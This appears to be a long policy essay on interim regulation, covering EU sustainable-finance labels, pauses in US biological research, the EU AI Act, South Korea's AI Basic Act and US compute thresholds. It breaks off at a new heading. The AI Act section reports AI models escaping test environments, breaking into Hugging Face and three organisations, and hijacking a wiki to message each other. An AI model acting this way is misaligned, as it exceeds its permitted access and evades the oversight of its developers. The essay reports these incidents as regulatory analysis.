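None of the tests has a numerical threshold. One manager could decide that a company contributed to an environmental objective because a fifth of its revenue came from wind turbines, while another could require half. The articles were meant to determine what a firm had to disclose about a product, not to certify its quality. But investors wanted a quick way to compare funds, and managers wanted to sell them, so the industry began to advertise "Article 8" and "Article 9" funds, often called light green and dark green. By the end of 2022, the two groups held more than half of the assets in EU funds, according to the fund-data company Morningstar.

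The managers' reading then conflicted with the regulators'. The Commission had said in July 2021 that an Article 9 fund should hold only sustainable investments, apart from assets such as cash and hedges. From January 2023, the new templates would require each fund to publish its minimum share of sustainable investments, which would expose funds that fell short. Morningstar counted 307 funds that moved down from Article 9 to Article 8 in the last three months of 2022. They held €175 billion, about 40% of the money in Article 9 funds.

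Most of these funds may have kept the same holdings. Their managers had changed their minds about what the wording required, or about the risk of being accused of greenwashing (exaggerating a product's environmental merits). The standards did not settle the definition either. They mainly covered how to report, while the missing detail was mainly about how much was enough to meet the act's three tests. In April 2023 the Commission confirmed that the act set no minimum requirements for these tests, and that managers had to make and disclose their own assessments.

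In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the two articles with three categories called Sustainable, Transition and ESG Basics (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). This amounts to accepting that people wanted labels. The proposal would also repeal the technical standards (Regulation Tomorrow, *Council agrees position on simpler transparency rules for sustainable financial products*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement on 19 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products*, 2026).

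Under the agreement, at least 70% of a product's investments must match its category's strategy, and all three categories exclude certain harmful sectors, according to the Anadolu Ajansı news report *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*. Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026) reports that the new rules will apply two years after their publication in the EU's Official Journal. They cannot start before late 2028, when the improvised labels will have been in use for more than seven and a half years.

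A fixed percentage will not end the arguments. In September, Eurosif (2026), an association of sustainable investors, criticised a parliamentary committee's version because a company still expanding in fossil fuels could qualify for the Transition category if it met conditions such as directing at least 20% of its capital spending to approved green activities. It also regretted that neither the committee nor the Council had kept the "no significant harm" test for the Sustainable category. The negotiators were at least arguing over written criteria, whereas managers had previously chosen their own.

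### Why one duty kept its meaning

The scope of the chemical duty has widened somewhat at the margins, but a plant owner today would understand it much as one would have in 1990. By contrast, the meaning of "sustainable investment" varied from one manager to the next.

Incentives probably explain most of the difference. No company advertises that it handles extremely hazardous substances, so owners had no reason to claim that the clause covered them when it did not. Fund managers wanted to be in Article 9 because it attracted customers. They chose their own category and judged whether they met its conditions, so they benefited from a generous reading until the regulators challenged it.

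The chemical duty also rested on standards that no single owner controlled, because engineers had written codes for storing dangerous chemicals long before 1990. Failures could cause explosions, which are hard to explain away. "Sustainable" had no comparable body of agreed practice in 2021, and a fund with weak holdings does not fail as visibly. A law that tells AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks is closer to the SFDR in this respect, unless independent standards for those frameworks exist.

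Enforcement also mattered, though probably less. Only EPA could bring cases under the clause, so it could apply one interpretation. National authorities in each member state supervised the SFDR, and a manager could sell the same fund across borders. But a single EU supervisor would also have lacked thresholds to apply.

Under the battery act, a bare duty to prevent fires could therefore safely start on day 180 if the industry already had decent fire codes. The legislature should be more careful about creating a status that owners would want, such as "certified safe warehouse", especially if insurers gave a discount for it, because every owner would have a reason to claim it on the loosest plausible reading of the act. The act should set minimum conditions for the status from the start, or ban use of the title until the regulator has written them.

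## Pauses that hold until rules are written: biological research

A pause bans a defined activity until a regulator has written a named rule setting its conditions, whereas provisional permission lets people carry on in the meantime. A hammer can also ban an activity, but only if the regulator misses a deadline. If the battery act stopped warehouses from storing lithium batteries starting on day 180, the ban would last 561 days, until the rule took effect. At the $100,000 a year assumed earlier, it would cost each owner about $154,000.

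American biologists have worked under several pauses since 1974. Most were requests or conditions on federal grants, so they were looser than the statutory duties described so far. But the people who imposed them had to define which research must stop and what would allow it to resume.

| Pause | Legal force | What had to stop | What would end it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Request from scientists | Two kinds of experiment | A conference, then federal guidelines | 7 months for most work, 23 until the guidelines |
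| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | City council vote, relying on good faith | Work needing the two highest levels of containment | A fixed date, later a local ordinance | 7 months |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Condition on federal funding | Experiments strengthening three kinds of virus | A federal review process | 38 months |
| Executive Order 14292, 2025 | Condition on federal funding | Experiments with any pathogen or toxin that could have one of seven outcomes | A new policy, then agencies' guidance | Still running in late July 2026, nearly 15 months after the order |

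### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment.

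In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

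The pause was voluntary, but scientists seem to have observed it almost universally. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. NIH's committee first met the day after the conference, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, and prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

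This pause led to a rule largely because the researchers who had stopped work helped write it. They had the expertise and wanted to get back to their experiments. The obvious objection is that they were judging the risks of their own research.

A voluntary halt can also end before the rules are published. After scientists announced in 2011 that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals, researchers agreed to stop such work. They resumed in January 2013, the month before the US government published its new policies, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

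The recombinant-DNA guidelines are still in force. NIH relaxed them considerably as experience accumulated, but their scope still depends on the technique a scientist uses, so a laboratory that studies a natural, unmodified pathogen may fall outside them. Scientists chose that definition in order to end a pause, and it has shaped biosafety policy for 50 years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement covering all biohazards. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the draft would add toxins, prions (infectious proteins) and unmodified agents that cause human disease.

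### A city adds its own rule

The NIH guidelines bound only institutions with NIH funding. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, where some residents did not think the guidelines were strict enough. In July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued them, the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work and expected the universities to observe it in good faith.

The council appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, to study the question, and extended the moratorium once while the board finished. The board recommended letting the research proceed with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city and added local requirements, including a city committee to oversee the work.

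The moratorium had two useful features. It expired unless the council voted to extend it, and the board had a single, limited question to answer. The city started with a finished set of federal rules, so seven months is not a realistic estimate for writing rules from scratch.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The phrase covers much ordinary biology, but the policy debate concerns experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Supporters say these experiments help scientists prepare vaccines and anticipate how viruses will evolve. Opponents fear that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic.

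In October 2014, after the bird flu controversy and a series of unrelated safety lapses in government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible, in mammals through the airways. The government asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop such experiments voluntarily. NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, sent 14 institutions a total of 18 letters identifying affected projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

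An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH eventually counted 21 affected projects and allowed ten to continue during the pause. Some involved adapting the MERS virus to mice, which it does not normally infect, so that researchers could test treatments. Because mice are mammals, such work fell within the definition even though it might not have made the virus more dangerous to people.

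The White House published guidance for a permanent review process in January 2017. But the pause continued until December, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for reviewing proposals before funding them. No other agency produced one. The HHS framework was narrower than the pause in one respect, because it applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that by 2022 government advisers were proposing to drop the requirement for a high fatality rate. Covid had shown that a virus could kill a small share of the people it infected and still cause a global disaster.

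The best-known dispute over the 2014 definition concerns the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In NIH-funded work, researchers there took the spike proteins, which help a virus enter cells, from eight coronaviruses and put them into a bat virus called WIV1. The modified viruses could infect human cells. Some critics argue that the pause should have covered the experiment. Others reply that WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the change did not enhance its transmissibility. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the later framework applied.

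*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns on the issue, describes an informal NIH committee's 2016 review of the project. Members privately discussed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions and let the work proceed. The definition of gain-of-function research required them to predict an experiment's result, so two careful reviewers could reasonably have disagreed. An article from ASBMB, the biochemists' society, notes there is no evidence that NIH-funded research caused the pandemic, but treats the dispute as a sign of widespread confusion over the term.

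### Executive Order 14292

The government published a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave it an A minus and found it clearer than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the policy was due to take effect.

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was complete. It also told them to end funding for such work by foreign entities in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight.

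To meet the definition, research had to be capable of causing "significant societal consequences" and had to seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes. These included making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, making it resistant to useful drugs, and recreating an extinct agent. The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus, but this pause could apply to any infectious agent or toxin.

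OSTP missed its deadlines by a wide margin.

| What the order required | Due | What happened | Days late | Position in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 3 August 2025 | Issued 5 November 2026 | 459 | Earlier requirements in doubt |
| Policy on dangerous gain-of-function research | 2 September 2025 | Issued 20 July 2026 | 321 | Funding paused |
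| Strategy for research without federal funding | 1 November 2025 | In July 2026, a working group was still to explore options | – | No pause |

Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts of the gain-of-function policy as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing the September date. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out another problem that July. Nobody could tell whether the policies that the 2024 document had been meant to replace still governed the research. The order had displaced a finished rule and put nothing clear in its place for work outside the pause. (The select-agent laws, which rest on statute, still applied.)

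No similar pause applied to orders of synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the executive order set aside earlier screening requirements and left it unclear what would follow. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether the new framework existed. When the framework came, it required recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology still has to develop the screening standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

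The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also keeps the gain-of-function pause in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up a single independent body to review borderline projects. It gives agencies 180 days to write the guidance in one passage and 120 in another. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November 2026. The longer one runs until 16 January 2027, so the pause could last into a third calendar year without breaching the longer deadline.

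### How NIH decided what to pause

NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research two days after the order. On 18 June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced immediate suspensions and gave grant holders 12 days to check their work for any such research the agency had missed. Although the order let agencies make exceptions, NIH refused to consider requests for them.

NIAID staff listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. NIH defended the order, saying that staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" and that the final decision on each project would follow the new OSTP policy. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces the statement.

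Because that policy was late, a project that had merely looked suspicious in July 2025 could not be cleared for at least a year. By then NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. NIH had flagged 12 of those under the part of the definition about drug resistance. According to the group, most of the 22 used common techniques to find out which genes help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. The group also cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers considered safe. A letter from Memoli listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

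The group has an interest in tuberculosis funding, and making an airborne pathogen resistant to a drug could be harmful. But its complaint matches NIH's own account that leadership overrode the experts' sorting. The American Society for Microbiology objected in a July 2025 letter that the paused research already faced heavy review.

The 2026 policy ends federal funding for dangerous research but lets research that is only potentially dangerous proceed after review. It explains "significant negative societal consequences" with examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Even so, Lipsitch said the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

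### Whether a pause gets the rule written

The argument for pauses is that people who want to resume work will press for a rule. The 1974 halt fits this well, and Executive Order 14292 allows a rough comparison. The same office had to write the gain-of-function policy and the DNA screening framework, but only the policy had a pause attached. The policy came out 441 days after the order and the framework 549 days after, although the policy's deadline was 30 days later than the framework's. The pause may have helped, but gain-of-function research was also the more prominent political issue, and a comparison of two documents is weak evidence.

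The pressure to finish the rules depends on whom the pause harms and who writes the rules. The 2025 pause harmed researchers, while the White House, which wrote the policy, wanted much of the research to stop for good. The pause therefore gave it most of what it wanted and little reason to hurry. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so researchers could not sue under it over the missed deadline the way advocacy groups had sued over phthalates. Exemptions can weaken the pressure too. When NIH released ten of 21 projects from the 2014 pause, it reduced the harm but left fewer scientists with a reason to demand the pause's end.

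### Whether the work moves or simply stops

Opponents of pauses often warn that the work will go elsewhere. The two federal funding pauses left room for work to move to the private sector, where a consulting firm estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place. But there is little good evidence that any work relocated.

The clearest example from the 1970s of research moving abroad came after the pauses had ended, and a strict permanent rule caused it. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene went to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the NIH guidelines required P4 containment and the team had no such laboratory at home. The company Genentech succeeded first by using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not then cover. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, still opened laboratories in Harvard's home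 city of Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city later became a world centre for the field. Companies may have preferred a settled local rule to a lenient but uncertain one.

The evidence that pauses catch harmless work is stronger. The 2014 pause caught mouse studies, and the 2025 pause caught some tuberculosis grants that NIH's own reviewers judged harmless. Some of this is unavoidable, because officials must define the activity before they have finished studying it. The damage depends mostly on how quickly a wrongly included project can be released. In 2025 NIH had experts who could have ruled on disputed projects, but its leadership told them not to. Anyone drafting a pause, including an emergency halting order of the kind some legislators propose for AI, could set up a small expert panel on the first day and require it to rule on each disputed project within, say, 30 days.

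## The EU AI Act: duties first, standards later

The EU's AI Act, which became law on 1 August 2024, gives each group of duties its own start date but does not pause the development of any AI model. Its drafters expected guidance and technical standards to be ready by each date. The timetable has since held for some duties and slipped for others.

| Duties | Original start | Detail available by then | Start after the 2026 amendments |
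|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Guidelines, two days late | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Code of practice, published 23 days earlier | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Standards unfinished | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | Standards unfinished when legislators moved the date | 2 August 2028 |

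### The bans

The banned uses include manipulating people in harmful ways and reading employees' emotions at work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. Companies had known the text of the bans for more than six months, so the delay mattered little.

The gap in enforcement was much longer. The Act's rules on fines for banned uses did not apply until August 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to August 2026. In the meantime, the Commission advised in its guidelines that people could rely on the bans in national courts and ask for injunctions. That gave the bans some force, as private lawsuits did for Brazil's privacy law, although a worker who suspects that software is reading her emotions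 may struggle to prove it.

### A year of duties without fines

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers to document these models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

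The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, could not fine them or compel them to provide information until 2 August 2026. Before then it held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It also promised that, for one year, it would not treat companies that had signed the code of practice as breaking it if they were acting in good faith but needed time to carry out every commitment. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). During those two years they need not meet even the minimum conditions that waste sites had to meet under interim status.

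The Commission had planned another form of supervision for the enforcement gap. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that a panel of independent scientists would send the AI Office "qualified alerts" about dangerous models. But when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it said the panel had only recently held its first meeting, so the alerts can have done little for most of the year they were meant to cover.

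Compliance that year was uneven. The Commission says most developers of the most advanced models signed the code, but many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. When the AI Office gained its powers, it sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had either not published the summary or not answered its informal questions.

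### The code of practice

Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. No such standard existed for general-purpose models in August 2025. Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until one is published.

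Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, and the code came out on 10 July. If it had not been ready by 2 August, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have imposed binding common rules instead. This power resembles a hammer but is weaker, because the Commission did not have to use it and nobody knew how strict the rules would be. The threat may have helped get the code finished, but the Commission also wanted its flagship law to start on time.

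The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a framework with tiers of risk, defined by what a model can do, and to say which safeguards it will apply at each tier. It must assess four risks in particular:

- helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
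- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The company sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, and it must generally let independent evaluators test the model. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious security breach, and ten days to report a death. Serious security breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company's systems.

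These deadlines are precise, but each company makes the central judgement itself, defining its own tiers and deciding when the remaining risk is acceptable. Fund managers similarly chose their own meaning of "sustainable" under the SFDR. The AI arrangement is somewhat stricter because one supervisor reads all the reports and can ask for changes.

By August 2025, 26 organisations had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

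A company may lawfully refuse to sign the code, but it must then show by other adequate means that it complies. The Commission said in July 2025 that companies that refuse might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Under the Act, it must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The advantage of signing is therefore mostly procedural. According to the preamble of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The law also removed the Commission's power to make a code valid throughout the EU by formal act. Signing has not protected companies from scrutiny either, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that reportedly face formal investigations, both signed all three chapters.

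### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act needed a way to decide which models carry systemic risk before anyone had agreed how to measure it. Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models. It then presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would cross that line in about 23 days. (The US federal threshold of 2023 was ten times higher.)

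This is a statutory default, so companies could apply it from the first day. About a dozen suppliers worldwide had exceeded it, according to the French consultancy inno³.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer, which knows the model best, as it is on businesses under California's Proposition 65. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

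Computing power is a rough measure of a model's capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that exceeded it in 2024. As chips get cheaper, more models also exceed the threshold without being near the frontier. The Act therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware.

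Under this light procedure, the Commission adopts a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. This is much closer to EPA's method for spill quantities than to OSHA's for workplace air. But the Act sets no date for reviewing the number, and the 2026 amending law did not change it.

As with the chemical limits, the companies with the best evidence have a reason to share it only when it supports a looser rule. Developers just over the threshold will argue that it is too low, but a developer whose efficient model falls just under it has no reason to volunteer that the model is dangerous. The Commission therefore depends on its own testing and on the panel to find dangerous models below the threshold. Missing one of these is more worrying for safety than covering a harmless model.

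### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The Act treats AI as high-risk when people use it for certain sensitive decisions in areas such as hiring, credit, exam marking and policing, or when it is a safety component of a regulated product. Developers' duties include managing risks, checking the quality of their data, keeping records and allowing for human oversight. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies to turn these requirements into technical standards, but the bodies fell well behind schedule.

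In September 2025 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, opposed a delay and stressed that the standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay. Under its proposal, the duties for high-risk uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, but no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council kept the 2027 date and dropped the option of an earlier start tied to the Commission's confirmation.

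The legislators made the better choice by setting a fixed date. A floating date would have had the same drawback as the Californian trial judge's order, which tied privacy enforcement to the regulator's progress. With a fixed date, everyone also knows when to be ready.

The final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original duties would have begun. The Council had adopted it on 29 June and the Official Journal had published it on 24 July, according to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a note by the Spanish law firm Garrigues. Some companies had correctly bet on a postponement, while others had spent money early to prepare for August.

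The legislators justified the delay by citing missing standards and guidance, and member states that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. They argued that starting on time would have greatly raised costs and led to different interpretations across the EU. The cost argument is strongest for products and some biometric systems, because without harmonised standards their makers may need approval from an independent assessment body, and few such bodies were ready.

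The case for waiting for standards is weaker for software that screens job applicants or borrowers. The Act lets developers of this software assess their own compliance, and they could have done that against the Act's text, under a good-faith standard like the one for general-purpose models. The Commission could also have written common specifications under Article 41 if the standards were late, but it had not done so.

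The delay harms people affected by these systems. More than 100 civil-society groups condemned the wider package of digital reforms as a historic rollback of rights, and the EU's data protection bodies asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

The delay will also last longer than 16 months for many systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the amended preamble, a system qualifies if its developer lawfully sold or supplied one unit of the same type and model before that date. A company can therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

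The law firm Steptoe notes that the amending law did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties were easier to put into effect because they cover few companies, have a single supervisor and came with a code of practice written for them. The high-risk duties cover thousands of companies in dozens of industries and depend on authorities in 27 countries.

The same law added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the ban's own terms, a general image generator is covered if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators thought another set of duties could not start without standards, but they let this ban start with the word "reasonable" as the test for safeguards. They had some justification,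 since a company can more easily tell whether its product creates nude images of people from their photographs than whether its hiring software is accurate enough.

### The first enforcement

From 2 August 2026, the AI Office can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also demand information, test models, and order developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model. Its resources for this work are modest. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

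Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and it can be fined if it ignores that too.

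Two incidents from the summer soon dominated the work. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a summary of a Euronews report (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control.

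Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal argument that the Act imposes no duties on a developer for an unreleased model, however dangerous it is. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, and both incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before their release.

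The Act may still cover these incidents. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use, and the word "development" would mean little if testing were always exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The Commission's guidelines treat later development from the same large training run as part of one model's life, so an unreleased version of a released model may be covered.

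Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues more broadly that the exemption covers only the period before any deployment, so a company loses it once it deploys a model to its own staff. That reading would close much of the gap, but it helps less when a model is only being tested. Under the Act, the exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A lawyer for the companies would answer that this phrase refers to planned trials, and that nobody planned the model's attack on Hugging Face.

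The Commission's case therefore looks strongest for the released model and weakest for a model that nobody outside the company had used. Whether a duty exists is a "whether" question in the sense used by American tax judges, and the code of practice cannot settle it, because a code can only describe how to carry out existing duties. Legislators amended the Act that same summer but left the exemption unchanged. The Council had finished its work before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

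The year without fines also leaves it unclear whether early breaches can be punished. OpenAI has filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over and used to send each other messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in spring 2026, when the duty to report applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission would not say when it received the report. If OpenAI was still late after 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine, the Commission could treat the delay as a continuing breach. A breach that ended before then would be much harder to punish, since nothing in the Act makes fines retroactive to the first year. Legislators can settle that question in advance, as California's did in its privacy statute.

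### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label certain output. They also have extra duties for "high-impact" uses, such as healthcare and lending, and for the most powerful models.

The Korean act left the computing threshold for those models to a presidential decree. Without the decree, no company would have had the safety duty, so the government had to finish it on time. The decree took effect on the same day as the act and set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A model must also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, officials reportedly knew of no model that met all the conditions.

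South Korea's science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. The earliest fines would come in January 2027. The ministry chose the length of this period and can extend it, as US regulators repeatedly did with their relief for swaps. EU legislators fixed the length of their grace period in the Act, so it ended on schedule even though companies had asked for more time.

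Korea's grace period probably matters less than it sounds, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Korean companies that neglect their safety duties can be fined only if they ignore an order to fix the problem. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $300 million.

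## US frontier AI law: from an interim compute threshold to state statutes

South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in American policy as an interim figure. President Joe Biden used it in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, and told the Commerce Department to replace it. The department never did, and the figure is now in state law.

### A default in an executive order

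Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

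The order left Commerce to define which models and clusters counted. "Until such technical conditions are defined", the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations at the time. The interim threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, a speed at which a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

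The order contained a second stopgap, which covered testing. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to disclose the results of any tests they had done on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself. They did not have to run these tests, so the amount they had to disclose depended on how much testing they chose to do.

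An executive order instructs officials but does not by itself bind companies, so the reporting duty depended on Commerce using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had done so. The government did not publish the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot judge what officials learned from them.

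In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have required companies to report each quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The proposal kept Biden's threshold for models and slightly narrowed the definition of a cluster.

Commerce had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later, Trump told agencies to identify actions taken under the old order that conflicted with his policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. Agencies that could not do so immediately had to provide "all available exemptions" in the meantime, according to the text on the legal website Counsel Stack. Biden had used an executive order to start a reporting duty in three months, far faster than most legislatures could have, but his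 successor could end it just as quickly.

### The California bill that made the number replaceable

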